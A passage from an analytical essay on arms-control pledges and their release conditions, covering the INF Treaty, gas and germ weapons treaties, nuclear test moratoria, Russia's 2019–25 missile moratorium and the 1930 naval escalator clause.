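While the treaty was suspended, the United States also had a duty not to obstruct its resumption. In March 2019 the Pentagon said it would start making parts for ground-launched cruise missiles. Making the parts was probably compatible with that duty, because the United States could have scrapped them if Russia had complied. Permanently deploying the missiles in Europe would have been much harder to defend.

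The United States withdrew under Article XV of the INF Treaty, which let either party leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Vienna Convention permits withdrawal under a treaty's own terms, so the United States only had to name the events, decide in good faith that they were grave enough and wait six months. It didn't have to prove a material breach. If Russia had not breached the treaty, as it claimed, breach could not justify the US suspension, but the withdrawal could still have been valid.

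Russia accused the United States of violating the treaty too. It said that the launchers at American Aegis Ashore missile-defence sites could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, and that American target missiles and armed drones were also violations. The United States denied all of this and maintained that the Aegis Ashore launchers lacked the equipment to fire offensive missiles. Liang reports that in 2020 Putin proposed inspections of the sites in Romania and Poland in return for inspections in Kaliningrad to check for the 9M729.

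The launcher charge deserved a serious answer, because the sites used a version of the Mk-41 naval launcher, and the US Army has since built Typhon, a ground-based system that uses another variant and can fire Tomahawks. That doesn't prove the European launchers could fire them too. A state that takes a countermeasure has to demand compliance and announce its response openly, so that the other side knows how to end it. Even a proven American violation would therefore not have made the 9M729 a lawful countermeasure, because Russia denied that its missile broke the treaty.

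After August 2019, neither state had any duty under the treaty to resume compliance. If Russia had destroyed every 9M729 the following month, the United States would still have been free to deploy intermediate-range missiles until it made a new commitment. During the suspension, by contrast, the United States had offered to return to the treaty if Russia complied.

The routes differ most in whether a state must come back once its rival behaves.

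| Route | Trigger | Notice | Permitted response | Does the duty revive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal clause | Whatever the treaty requires; under the INF Treaty, extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | Whatever the treaty requires; six months under the INF Treaty | Leave the treaty | No, unless the parties make a new agreement |
| Termination for breach (Article 60) | Material breach; in a many-party treaty, all the other parties must agree | Written notice, normally three months | End the treaty | No, unless the parties make a new agreement |
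| Suspension for breach (Article 60) | Material breach; to act alone in a many-party treaty, a state must be specially affected or show a radical change in every party's position | Written notice, normally three months | Stop performing, without obstructing resumption | Yes, when the suspension ends |
| Changed circumstances (Article 62) | Unforeseen, fundamental change that radically transforms the remaining obligations | Written notice, normally three months | Leave or suspend the treaty | Only after a suspension |
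| Countermeasure (Articles 49–54) | Wrongful act against the injured state | Demand for compliance, then notice and an offer to negotiate; shorter if urgent | Temporary, proportionate non-performance towards the wrongdoer | The duty never ends; performance resumes after the wrongdoer complies |
| Revocation of a declaration (principle 10) | A reason that makes revocation non-arbitrary | No fixed period | Withdraw or amend the declaration | No, unless the state makes a new declaration |

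## What did states do when an enemy used gas or germ weapons they had renounced?

In the Hague declaration of 1899, the first treaty specifically against gas, the parties agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". According to the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the declaration applied only in wars between its parties. It stopped binding them once a state outside the declaration joined either side, even if that state used no gas. The declaration had no rule for what would happen if a party broke its promise.

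Bunn (1969), in *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare*, counts 27 parties to the 1899 Hague declaration on asphyxiating gas, including every state at the conference except the United States. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, had objected that gas shells were not yet in practical use and that gas was as humane as other weapons. By its terms, the declaration stopped binding the parties once a non-party joined a war between them, so it lapsed when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. By then both sides had been using gas for well over a year and had justified it on other grounds.

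### From Ypres to Loos

On 22 April 1915, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany could claim that the declaration did not cover the attack because cylinders are not projectiles. Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, conceded in the House of Commons that the declaration mentioned only projectiles, but said that it was obviously aimed at the gas and not the means of spreading it (Hansard, 1915).

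German officials and lawyers also claimed that France had broken the declaration first and that Germany was retaliating. France had fired tear gas, which it did not regard as asphyxiating or deleterious. The legal historian Miloš Vec reports that Germany offered its justifications after the attack, and that modern scholars firmly reject the claim of reprisal. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the argument that the cylinders were lawful, because a state that pleads reprisal accepts that its act would otherwise be unlawful.

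Britain did not ask Germany to stop using gas. When an MP suggested complaining through the American ambassador, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, replied that the Germans knew what they were doing and that time would be better spent on countering the gas (Hansard, *Asphyxiating Gases Use by Germans*). In a House of Lords debate on 18 May (Hansard, 1915), the war secretary, Lord Kitchener, said Britain and France would use "similar methods" to remove an "enormous and unjustifiable disadvantage". Lord Lansdowne, who spoke next, called these methods "suitable reprisals".

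Kitchener and Lansdowne gave different reasons, and the difference affects when Britain should have stopped using gas. A reprisal should end once the enemy stops its violation, but the disadvantage Kitchener described would last as long as Germany had gas it might use again. He didn't offer to stop if Germany did. The British commander, Sir John French, was blunter. In a private cable quoted by the writer Dave Roos, he urged Kitchener to turn the Germans' weapon against them and "stick at nothing". The Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London appealed to the government not to descend to the enemy's level.

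British troops first released gas at Loos on 25 September 1915. In a despatch in The London Gazette (1915), their commander, Sir John French, wrote that repeated German gas attacks had "compelled" him to do so. He claimed "marked success", but Roos thinks the British had little success.

Retaliating with gas did not restore restraint in the First World War. The belligerents used about 3,900 tons of gas in 1915 and about 65,000 tons in 1918, and Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917. The ICRC notes in an article on wartime reprisals that each side claimed it was only retaliating. In 1918 the German jurist Josef Kohler argued that gas had become lawful because both sides had used it. The International Court of Justice later rejected a similar argument in the Danube case.

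The Red Cross appealed to the belligerents to give up gas on 6 February 1918. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, said the Allies were ready to declare an end to their use of gas if the Central Powers did the same, according to the ICRC's history of the appeal. The formal Allied reply in May supported an agreement but blamed Germany for starting gas warfare. The Allies had no way to be sure that Germany would keep its side of an agreement. *Poison Gas* (1918), a New Zealand press report in the Gisborne Times, described them as having no confidence in German promises and insisting on an effective guarantee. Germany replied in September, blaming the Allies, and the war ended two months later without an agreement.

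### How the Geneva Protocol became a no-first-use pledge

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of gas and germ weapons in war, and its text doesn't give a victim permission to reply in kind. But the parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". Zanders, in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, takes this phrase to mean that the pledges were a contract between states, which no longer applies once a party breaks it. If one belligerent used gas, another party to the war could then retaliate with gas or germs. The Protocol also left a party free to use them against colonies, insurgent groups and states that had not joined.

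When France ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1926, it added a reservation under which the Protocol would "ipso facto cease to be binding" towards any enemy state whose armed forces or allies violated it. Britain, the Soviet Union and many other states later made similar reservations. Unlike the later rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the French reservation did not require a material breach or notice, and it applied even if France was not the victim.

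France could also be released from its pledge towards an enemy that had not used gas itself, if one of that enemy's allies had. Bunn considers a Cold War case in which East Germany attacks West Germany with gas and the Western allies retaliate against the Soviet Union. He defends the rule partly because it gives governments a reason to restrain their allies, since one ally's gas attack could expose all of them to retaliation.

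The United States ratified the Protocol only in 1975, with a narrower reservation than France's. Like the French one, it applies when an enemy or its allies violate the Protocol, and it releases the United States only towards that enemy. But NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* explains that the United States reserved only the use of chemical weapons, as the Netherlands had done in 1930. A germ attack could therefore free the United States to use gas, but no attack could free it to use germs. The French reservation suspended the whole Protocol, so a gas attack could in principle have freed France to reply with germs.

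Neither reservation set a minimum size for the breach. This mattered because governments disagreed about what the Protocol covered. When the United States used tear gas in Vietnam, it argued that the Protocol did not apply to riot-control agents, while the Soviet Union and its allies argued that it did. Under the Soviet view, an enemy's use of tear gas could have released a state with a French-style reservation to use mustard gas. Bunn suggests that the law on reprisals would still limit retaliation. One list of requirements he cites includes trying lawful means first and keeping the response proportionate.

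Germany joined the Geneva Protocol in 1929 without a reservation, but this probably put it at little disadvantage. Bunn cites the International Law Commission's view that a reservation also changes what other parties owe the state that made it. On that view, France's reservation, which let it use gas after a German breach, also let Germany use gas if France broke the protocol first.

### Why the pledge held in Europe

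The Protocol failed its first major test in Ethiopia. Italy had joined it in 1928 without a reservation, but used mustard gas during its invasion of 1935–36, claiming to be responding to Ethiopian atrocities. Ethiopia was also a party, but it had no gas to retaliate with, so release from its pledge did not help. Britain and France had gas, but their reservations released them only towards enemies, and they were not at war with Italy.

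Japan used gas in China from 1937. This did not breach the Geneva Protocol, which Japan had signed but not ratified, though Japan had accepted the Hague declaration of 1899. China had little means of retaliating in kind. Japan also used germ weapons in China, and a Soviet military tribunal convicted several Japanese for this in 1949.

At the start of the Second World War, Britain and France reaffirmed that they would observe the Protocol if Germany did, and Germany replied that it would. In May 1942 Winston Churchill extended the British threat to protect an ally, warning in a broadcast that Britain would use gas against military targets in Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. The British reservation allowed this because it released Britain from its obligations towards any enemy that violated the Protocol, whoever the victim was.

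The United States was not a party to the Protocol, because the Senate had never voted on it. The State Department wanted to tell Japan that America would comply if others did, but in February 1942 the war secretary, Henry Stimson, urged the government to "keep our mouths shut". He apparently worried that the army was not ready to retaliate. That June, after Chinese reports of gas attacks, President Franklin Roosevelt threatened to retaliate if Japan continued. On 8 June 1943, when the army was better prepared, he made a general pledge that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did so first, and promised "full and swift retaliation in kind" for an attack on any of the Allies. Bunn points out that Roosevelt directed this threat at the state that used gas, whereas the French reservation also covered that state's allies.

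In the Second World War, the main European belligerents never used gas against each other on the battlefield. Bunn draws on a history by Major F. J. Brown, who had studied many British internal papers and concluded that Britain was deterred mainly by fear of German retaliation. Germany feared retaliation too, but many of its leaders also disliked gas, and its forces were poorly prepared to use it, partly because the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to make it. Brown thought treaties had helped indirectly, by strengthening soldiers' dislike of gas and giving them an excuse for not preparing to use it. Bunn gives the Geneva Protocol somewhat more credit, for setting the standard that threats of retaliation enforced.

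Britain did not rule out using gas first. It considered gas as a last resort against a German invasion, and in July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany. They advised against such attacks. Neither use would have been a response to a German gas attack, so Britain's reservation would not have released it from its pledge.

Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for American restraint towards Japan in 1945. Germany had been defeated, Japan had a much smaller stock of gas, and American planners thought gas might shorten the war. Japan's gas attacks in China had also arguably met the condition in Roosevelt's statement, releasing the United States from it. Yet the joint chiefs of staff never recommended using gas. Bunn thinks officers' distaste for it probably played a major part, and that Roosevelt's statement would have been another obstacle.

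In 1944 Japan also made a conditional pledge, telling the United States through neutral diplomats that it would not use gas, on the assumption that Allied troops would not either. Japanese records mention a legal obligation, the larger American stockpile and the vulnerability of Japan's home islands. This suggests that a threat of retaliation can help restrain even a state that has not joined the treaty, though the records don't show how much each reason counted.

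### Iraq's gas attacks and the Soviet germ programme

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran during their war of 1980–88, causing tens of thousands of casualties. In 1984 UN specialists confirmed chemical attacks on Iranian troops, and in 1986 the Security Council condemned Iraq by name for using chemical weapons. Both states were parties to the Protocol, and Iraq had reserved the right to retaliate. On Bunn's account of how reservations work, Iran could have relied on the same right against Iraq.

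Whether Iran ever retaliated with gas is disputed. The evidence that it did is weak, and nobody has shown that it did so on anything like Iraq's scale. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted that his country had used gas but claimed that Iran had used it first. UN investigators found Iraqi soldiers with chemical injuries in 1987 but did not establish who had caused them, and the gas may have been Iraq's own, blown back onto its positions. American officials suggested that both sides had used gas at Halabja, the Kurdish town where a chemical attack killed thousands of people in March 1988, but the evidence points strongly to Iraq alone. Iran later acknowledged that it had begun a chemical weapons programme late in the war but denied using the weapons.

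Iraq continued its gas attacks until the last months of the war despite Iran's apparent restraint, and some of the heaviest came in 1988. But Iran was in no position to retaliate for much of the war, so the case offers little evidence about whether a credible threat would have stopped Iraq. As in Ethiopia, the right to retaliate was of little use to a state without the weapon. The attacks did lead the UN to set up a lasting procedure in 1987 for investigating alleged chemical and germ attacks, with the Protocol as its legal foundation, according to Zanders.

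The Soviet Union broke a different kind of pledge, an unconditional one. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon reaffirmed that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons, but he gave up germ weapons altogether, whatever other states did. The United States then destroyed its stockpile of germ weapons. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, all parties undertook "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

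In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation and demanded an explanation, but it learned the scale of the Soviet germ-weapons programme only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. American accusations that Soviet allies had used toxins in South-East Asia remain disputed.

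The United States did not resume making germ weapons. Nixon had not made his renunciation conditional on Soviet conduct. The convention gives parties no right to retaliate in kind, though like the INF Treaty it has a withdrawal clause, which requires three months' notice. The United States and Britain instead pressed Moscow in private and, in 1992, agreed with Russia on visits to suspected sites. The visits ended in the mid-1990s without settling all the doubts about Russia's military laboratories.

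The United States sacrificed less through restraint than Iran did. Nixon's advisers had doubted that germ weapons were of much military use, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union, as far as is known, never used its germ weapons against America, whereas Iranian soldiers were dying from gas. American restraint also failed to reassure Moscow. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed the United States had really ended its programme.

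### Why the newer conventions bind in any circumstances

Zanders explains that most states have now withdrawn their reservations to the Geneva Protocol, which kept a right to retaliate with gas or germ weapons, because that right contradicted their promises in two later conventions not to own such weapons. Britain gave up its right to retaliate with germ weapons in 1991 and with gas in 2002.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended the existing rule on germ weapons to gas. Its parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Zanders contrasts this with the Protocol's phrase "as between themselves". Each state now commits itself separately, and the ban still binds it if another party cheats or if it is fighting a state that never joined, such as North Korea.

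The United States at first wanted to keep about 2 per cent of its chemical weapons stockpile until every state able to make such weapons had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped this demand and announced that, once the convention took effect, the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation.

A state that wants to be able to retaliate in kind can't disarm completely, because it needs a stockpile, trained troops and perhaps a factory. Its rivals can't easily tell whether it is preparing to reply or to attack first. A right to retaliate also invites false or exaggerated claims that the enemy used gas first, like those Germany made about France and Iraq made about Iran. Under the convention, neither claim would justify using gas even if it were true.

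States give up some deterrence by accepting this rule. If Brown was right about Britain and Germany, fear of retaliation in kind helped to prevent gas warfare in Europe. Gas also imposes a burden that other weapons don't, because troops who expect it must fight in masks and heavy suits. When only one side has gas, only the other side bears that burden. Kitchener complained of a similar disadvantage in 1915, and states that destroy their stockpiles accept that a cheat may impose it on them.

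Supporters of the convention can answer that states have other ways to deter an attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, Bush warned Iraq of the strongest possible response if it used chemical or germ weapons, and Iraq did not use them against the coalition. Historians still disagree about whether the threat was the reason. This answer also suits a power with a large air force or nuclear weapons better than a state in Iran's position. The convention is meant to help weaker states by allowing all parties to keep protective equipment and by offering assistance to any party attacked or threatened with chemical weapons.

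Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but later used chemical weapons again, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase three days later. A year later, a chlorine attack in Douma killed dozens of people, and the United States, Britain and France launched further strikes. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights. No other party cited Syria's breaches as a reason to rebuild its own chemical arsenal.

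A party can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice by invoking its supreme interests. But the customary ban on using gas first would still apply to it, as would the Geneva Protocol if it had joined that too.

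## How have moratoria on testing and deploying weapons ended?

A moratorium usually rests on separate declarations, each with its own conditions, rather than on a single text like the Geneva Protocol. One government may therefore be free to resume while another is still bound. This happened during the nuclear test pause of 1958–61, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began without a treaty.

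### The nuclear test pause of 1958–61

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests on 31 March 1958, just after finishing a series of them. Its decree left it free to test again if other powers continued, and they did. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, counted more than thirty American explosions in the Pacific between late April and late July. He told *Pravda* that these tests released his country from an obligation it had "unilaterally assumed", and the Soviet diplomat Arkadev (1958) sent his replies to the United Nations in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. The Western governments had never promised to stop, so they had committed no breach. In *Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles*, Cumming told the US secretary of state that Moscow had been exploiting a normal interval between its tests, knowing that the Americans had a series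 planned for the summer.

On 22 August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to withhold American nuclear tests for a year from the start of test-ban talks, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union" (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*). Britain made a similar offer. Time magazine reported a second condition, that the Soviet Union keep negotiating towards a workable inspection system. The Western pause and the talks in Geneva both began on 31 October.

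The Soviet Union exploded one device the next day and another on 3 November, according to a chronology in *Nuclear Tests* by Australia's prime minister, Robert Menzies (1961). The Soviet Union had no pledge in force at the time, although Menzies called the tests a "flagrant breach of faith". It had declared in August that it was free to test, and its UN ambassador, Valerian Zorin, had said it would go on testing until it roughly matched the Western powers' total for 1958.

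The Soviet tests triggered the American release clause. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that they relieved the United States "from any obligation under its offer". He nevertheless continued the suspension "for the time being" and warned that he would reconsider if the Soviet Union did not stop testing soon. The Soviet Union then stopped for almost three years. Eisenhower's restraint may have helped, although the Soviet Union had just completed an intensive series of tests and had less need for more.

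In August 1959 Britain said it would not test nuclear weapons while useful discussions continued at Geneva. On 28 August the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. *Atom Tests* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, quotes the condition, which would free the Soviet Union from its pledge only "in the case of resumption of nuclear weapons tests by them".

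The United States extended its one-year commitment not to test nuclear weapons to the end of December 1959, then let it expire. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would not do so without announcing it first. As of January 1960, the Soviet Union had promised not to test as long as the West didn't, while the United States had promised only to give warning. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refrained from testing for another twenty months.

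France, which was not part of the pause, exploded its first nuclear device in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961.

On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a device less than two days later, on 1 September, but the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the announcement records that American intelligence had learned of it beforehand. On 3 September President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an immediate end to tests in the atmosphere, without any new inspections. Khrushchev refused, arguing that the United States had already prepared shafts and tunnels in Nevada and would improve its weapons underground.

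Kennedy ordered American tests to resume before that refusal. His *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961), issued on 5 September after the third Soviet explosion, limited them to the laboratory and underground and left the offer open until 9 September. The first American test followed in mid-September, but the United States did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962. Britain also resumed testing, though Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* finds that it was very reluctant and did so mainly to support the United States.

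Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that the two sides carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. The treaty of August 1963 restored restraint only in part. It banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space but allowed them underground, where they became routine, and France and China did not join.

### Did the French tests free the Soviet Union?

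The Soviet government defended its decision in a statement that Zorin reproduced in his letter to the United Nations of 14 September 1961. It blamed France's tests and Western military preparations during the two blocs' crisis over West Berlin. It asked whether the Americans and British would have tolerated tests by Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, while every other power abstained. Khrushchev later added that NATO had divided the work, with the United States and Britain dragging out the talks while France exploded bombs and shared the results.

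The comparison with Czechoslovakia is partly convincing. If the Soviet Union had offered restraint so that neither bloc would gain on the other, a test by any member of NATO partly defeated that purpose. "Western Powers" could also be read to include France.

But the Soviet Union had promised not to test unless the Western powers *resumed* testing, and France had never tested when the Soviet Union made that pledge in 1959. In the same announcement, the Soviet Union offered to sign a test ban with the American and British governments, which suggests that it meant those two powers. The pledge also had no condition about allies, whereas the Soviet reservation to the Geneva Protocol released the Soviet Union if an enemy's allies used gas.

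The Soviet Union was also slow to object, first raising the French tests at Geneva in March 1961, more than a year after they began, according to Menzies. The Soviet government said it had warned that it would have to resume testing if France continued, but it seems to have treated its pledge as intact until it was ready to test. Eisenhower, by contrast, declared himself released within a week but chose not to resume testing.

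In its statement of 31 August, the Soviet government said that the United States was about to test underground and was looking for a pretext. It did not mention its 1959 pledge. An expected American test did not meet the pledge's condition for release, and neither did Eisenhower's announcement that he was free to resume testing, so the Soviet Union very probably broke a pledge that was still in force. It could reasonably complain that it had promised restraint while the United States had promised only to give notice before resuming, but it could have responded by openly withdrawing its pledge in 1960.

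The Soviet Union had prepared to resume testing well in advance. In CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an estimate dated 7 September, American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders had probably made the decision in late July, but that work at the test sites had been under way for many months. They thought the Soviet leaders had earlier expected the United States to resume first, which would have put the blame on Washington and freed Moscow to test. The United States did not test, and Moscow went ahead anyway. The agencies cited the Berlin crisis and military needs, such as developing missile defences, as motives, but did not list the French tests.

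Khrushchev complained in 1958 that a one-year pause was meaningless because a year was exactly how long it took to prepare the next series of tests. If that was true of the Soviet tests of September 1961, preparations began around autumn 1960, well before the Berlin crisis reached its height. In October 1960, he told Menzies that the suspension of tests was becoming less important.

Menzies concluded that the Soviet negotiators had been taking part in a sham. His conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a government that expected its rival to resume testing would also prepare. The United States had openly continued its weapons research throughout the pause, and it tested less than two weeks after Kennedy's order. Preparing a site broke neither side's pledge, since both had promised only to stop test explosions. But the Soviet preparations weaken the claim that events in the summer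 of 1961 forced Moscow to act.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium of 1985–87

In April 1985 the Soviet Union, under Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to stop nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* describes two versions of the offer. The Soviet news agency Tass implied the tests would stop whatever the United States did. A message to an American research centre said the moratorium "could" take effect, "given the acceptance of other nuclear powers". Eugene Carroll, a retired admiral and the centre's deputy director, called the wording "troublesome" because it was unclear whether the pledge depended on an American one.

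At the end of July 1985, Gorbachev decided that the Soviet Union would stop testing from 6 August until the end of the year, whatever others did. It would continue the moratorium after 1 January 1986 only as long as the United States also refrained from testing.

President Ronald Reagan's administration declined to stop testing. It said that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and up to date, and that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of its own, as it had in March 1958. American tests continued, which broke no promise but meant that Gorbachev's pledge would expire under its own terms at the new year.

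Gorbachev extended the Soviet test moratorium, first to the end of March 1986 and then until the next American test after that. The United States tested on 10 April. The next day the Soviet government declared that it was no longer bound, but it did not test, just as Eisenhower had claimed a release in 1958 without using it. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident later that month, Gorbachev renewed the moratorium until August, and then in August until the end of the year.

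The Soviet government's final warning was much clearer than the one in 1961. In December 1986 it said that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February, after a pause of almost nineteen months.

The United States did not need to respond, because it had never stopped testing. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and both Russia and the United States signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996. The treaty has still not entered into force. Neither country has openly exploded a nuclear device since signing it, but they now dispute whether secret tests have taken place.

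Gorbachev eventually stopped renewing his moratorium after the United States refused his generous offer. The Soviet Union could call the refusal short-sighted, but the United States had broken no promise, so an American breach did not end the moratorium.

### Russia's missile moratorium of 2019–25

The INF Treaty, which covered certain ground-launched missiles, ended in 2019. President Vladimir Putin then declared that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until U.S.-made ones were deployed there, according to Liang. He invited the United States to make the same pledge.

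The United States and its NATO allies rejected Russia's offer almost immediately, arguing that its moratorium was broken from the start because Russia had already deployed the 9M729 missile. Russia still denied that the missile was a banned type. If NATO was right, it gained nothing from the pledge in regions where the 9M729 was already deployed, and an American promise in return would have been one-sided.

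In December 2021 Russia proposed a different arrangement, under which neither country would deploy such missiles outside its own territory or within range of the other. The United States was willing to discuss limits but broke off the wider talks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Neither this proposal nor the earlier one bound the United States.

The deployments that Moscow later cited began in September 2023, when the US Navy took a containerised launcher called the Mk-70 to the Danish island of Bornholm for an exercise. In 2024 the US Army took its Typhon launcher to the Philippines for exercises and kept it there long after they ended. Typhon troops also joined an exercise in Australia in July 2025. Both launchers are designed to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, though Liang notes that the Navy had not yet tested one from the Mk-70.

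Russia warned during the Philippine deployment that the move would trigger its withdrawal from the moratorium. Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* reports that Putin made the same threat in summer 2024, after the United States announced "episodic deployments" of long-range weapons in Germany. Russia also said that year that it would resume producing intermediate- and shorter-range missiles, which a moratorium on deployment did not forbid.

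On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium on intermediate-range missiles. According to Associated Press' *Russia will no longer abide by self-imposed moratorium on intermediate-range missiles* (2025), the ministry cited American plans to station Typhon and the hypersonic missile Dark Eagle in Germany from 2026. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Russia "no longer has any limitations".

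Russia's claim is strongest in East Asia, where Typhon had stayed in the Philippines for more than a year. A Tomahawk fired from there would fall well short of Russia, but Putin's condition did not require the missiles to be within reach. It applied by "region", a term he never defined. If the Philippines and Russia's Pacific coast belong to one region, Russia was arguably free to deploy missiles there.

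The case for Europe is much weaker. Putin had promised restraint until American missiles "are deployed", but the Mk-70's visit to Denmark was an exercise two years earlier, and the German deployments were only plans. The phrase "U.S.-made" would cover launchers and missiles that Germany bought for its own army. Its defence minister said in July 2025 that Germany wanted to buy them, but it did not yet have them.

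Russia also pointed to the Precision Strike Missile, which the United States had tested beyond 499 kilometres. HIMARS rocket launchers can fire the missile, and Russia argued that under the INF Treaty's rules this test would ban every HIMARS launcher. Several European armies use HIMARS, so by this argument much of Europe would count as a region with banned American weapons. But the treaty was no longer in force, and Putin's condition applied to missiles, not to every launcher that could fire one.

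Russia's own conduct makes a broad reading of "deployed" awkward. It fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024, nine months before it ended the moratorium. If Russia argued that firing a missile is not the same as deploying it, it would be hard to maintain that the United States had deployed missiles in Denmark by taking a launcher to an exercise.

On 1 August 2025, three days before the announcement, Putin said that serial production of the Oreshnik had begun, and Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, said preparations to receive it would finish that year. As in 1961, preparations were far along before the government declared itself free. In December 2025 Russia announced that Oreshnik missiles had gone on duty in Belarus. The US Army had taken Typhon to Japan for an exercise in September and removed it that autumn. The exercise in Japan might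 strengthen Russia's case in Asia, but because Russia's condition applied region by region, it could not justify a deployment in Belarus.

Restraint has not returned. Putin promised to hold back only "until" American missiles arrived, so their later removal would not revive the pledge.

### Exchanges, offers and conditions that their author judges

None of the three moratoria was a full exchange of promises. The testing pause of 1958–61 came closest, but the Soviet pledge of August 1959 and the American commitment overlapped for only four months. When the Soviet Union broke its pledge in 1961, the United States was no longer bound by a promise not to test, so it needed no release. The White House (1961) said only that the Soviet decision left the United States to decide what its own interests required.

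The breach still mattered, because other governments were judging who had resumed first. India had written in July 1961 that any state that resumed testing would be primarily responsible for the consequences. In *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations*, Stevenson (1961) urged Kennedy to ask the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, whether he still thought so. When the United States returned to atmospheric tests in April 1962, Nehru expressed concern but noted that the Soviet Union had broken the agreement to stop. *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27* forwarded a State Department analysis that found foreign reactions milder than expected, partly because of the Soviet breach. American officials had an interest in that finding and made it within days of the first test, but they also recorded criticism from Ghana, Egypt and Iraq.

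Unlike a party to a true exchange, a government whose offer of a moratorium goes unanswered has lost nothing it was promised. It can make the offer after its own tests, so the rival may reasonably suspect a trick. But it can also extend the offer as long as it likes, as Gorbachev did, and it owes the rival little explanation when the stated period ends. If it promised restraint for a fixed period without conditions, it remains bound for the whole period even if the rival refuses to join.

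Russia's missile moratorium was also an unanswered offer, but it had no end date, and Russia alone decided whether its condition had been met. No inspector or court could rule that an exercise in Denmark was not a deployment in Europe. Other governments could still compare the announcement with Putin's words, which reserved less freedom than Russia later claimed. A government that wanted others to trust such a pledge could name the regions it covers and say how long a launcher must stay before it counts as deployed, which would leave the government less room to decide later that its rival had released it.

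## Can a breach release a party only in part?

A breach can release a party from only part of its pledge. Suppose A, B and C agree not to deploy a weapon, W, and A wants to be able to respond if B cheats. The agreement could free A only towards B, as reservations to the Geneva Protocol freed the states that made them only towards the offending side. It could let A deploy W but not a deadlier weapon. It could also limit A to as many Ws as B has, and require A to withdraw them when B does. By contrast, when Russia ended its missile moratorium in 2025, the Kremlin said that no limitations remained.

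These limits suit some weapons better than others. A can fire gas at B's troops without harming C, but a missile that can reach both countries threatens both, whatever A says about its target. A limit on numbers works only if A can count B's weapons.

### The escalator clause of 1930

The naval treaties of the 1930s tried to limit how far a party was released from its commitments. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines that Britain, the United States and Japan could keep. France and Italy could not settle their differences and stayed outside these caps. Their rivalry in the Mediterranean worried Britain, so the three powers added Article 21, which became known as the escalator clause.

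A party could exceed its cap if it thought new ships built by an outsider materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much tonnage it wanted to add, in which category and why. They could then make a proportionate increase in the same category. The clause did not require a breach, since France and Italy had never accepted the caps.

Britain used the clause in 1936. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its cap, citing more than 70 submarines that other European states had begun or planned. The United States replied that it would "very reluctantly" do the same. Japan decided to keep extra submarines as well as extra destroyers.

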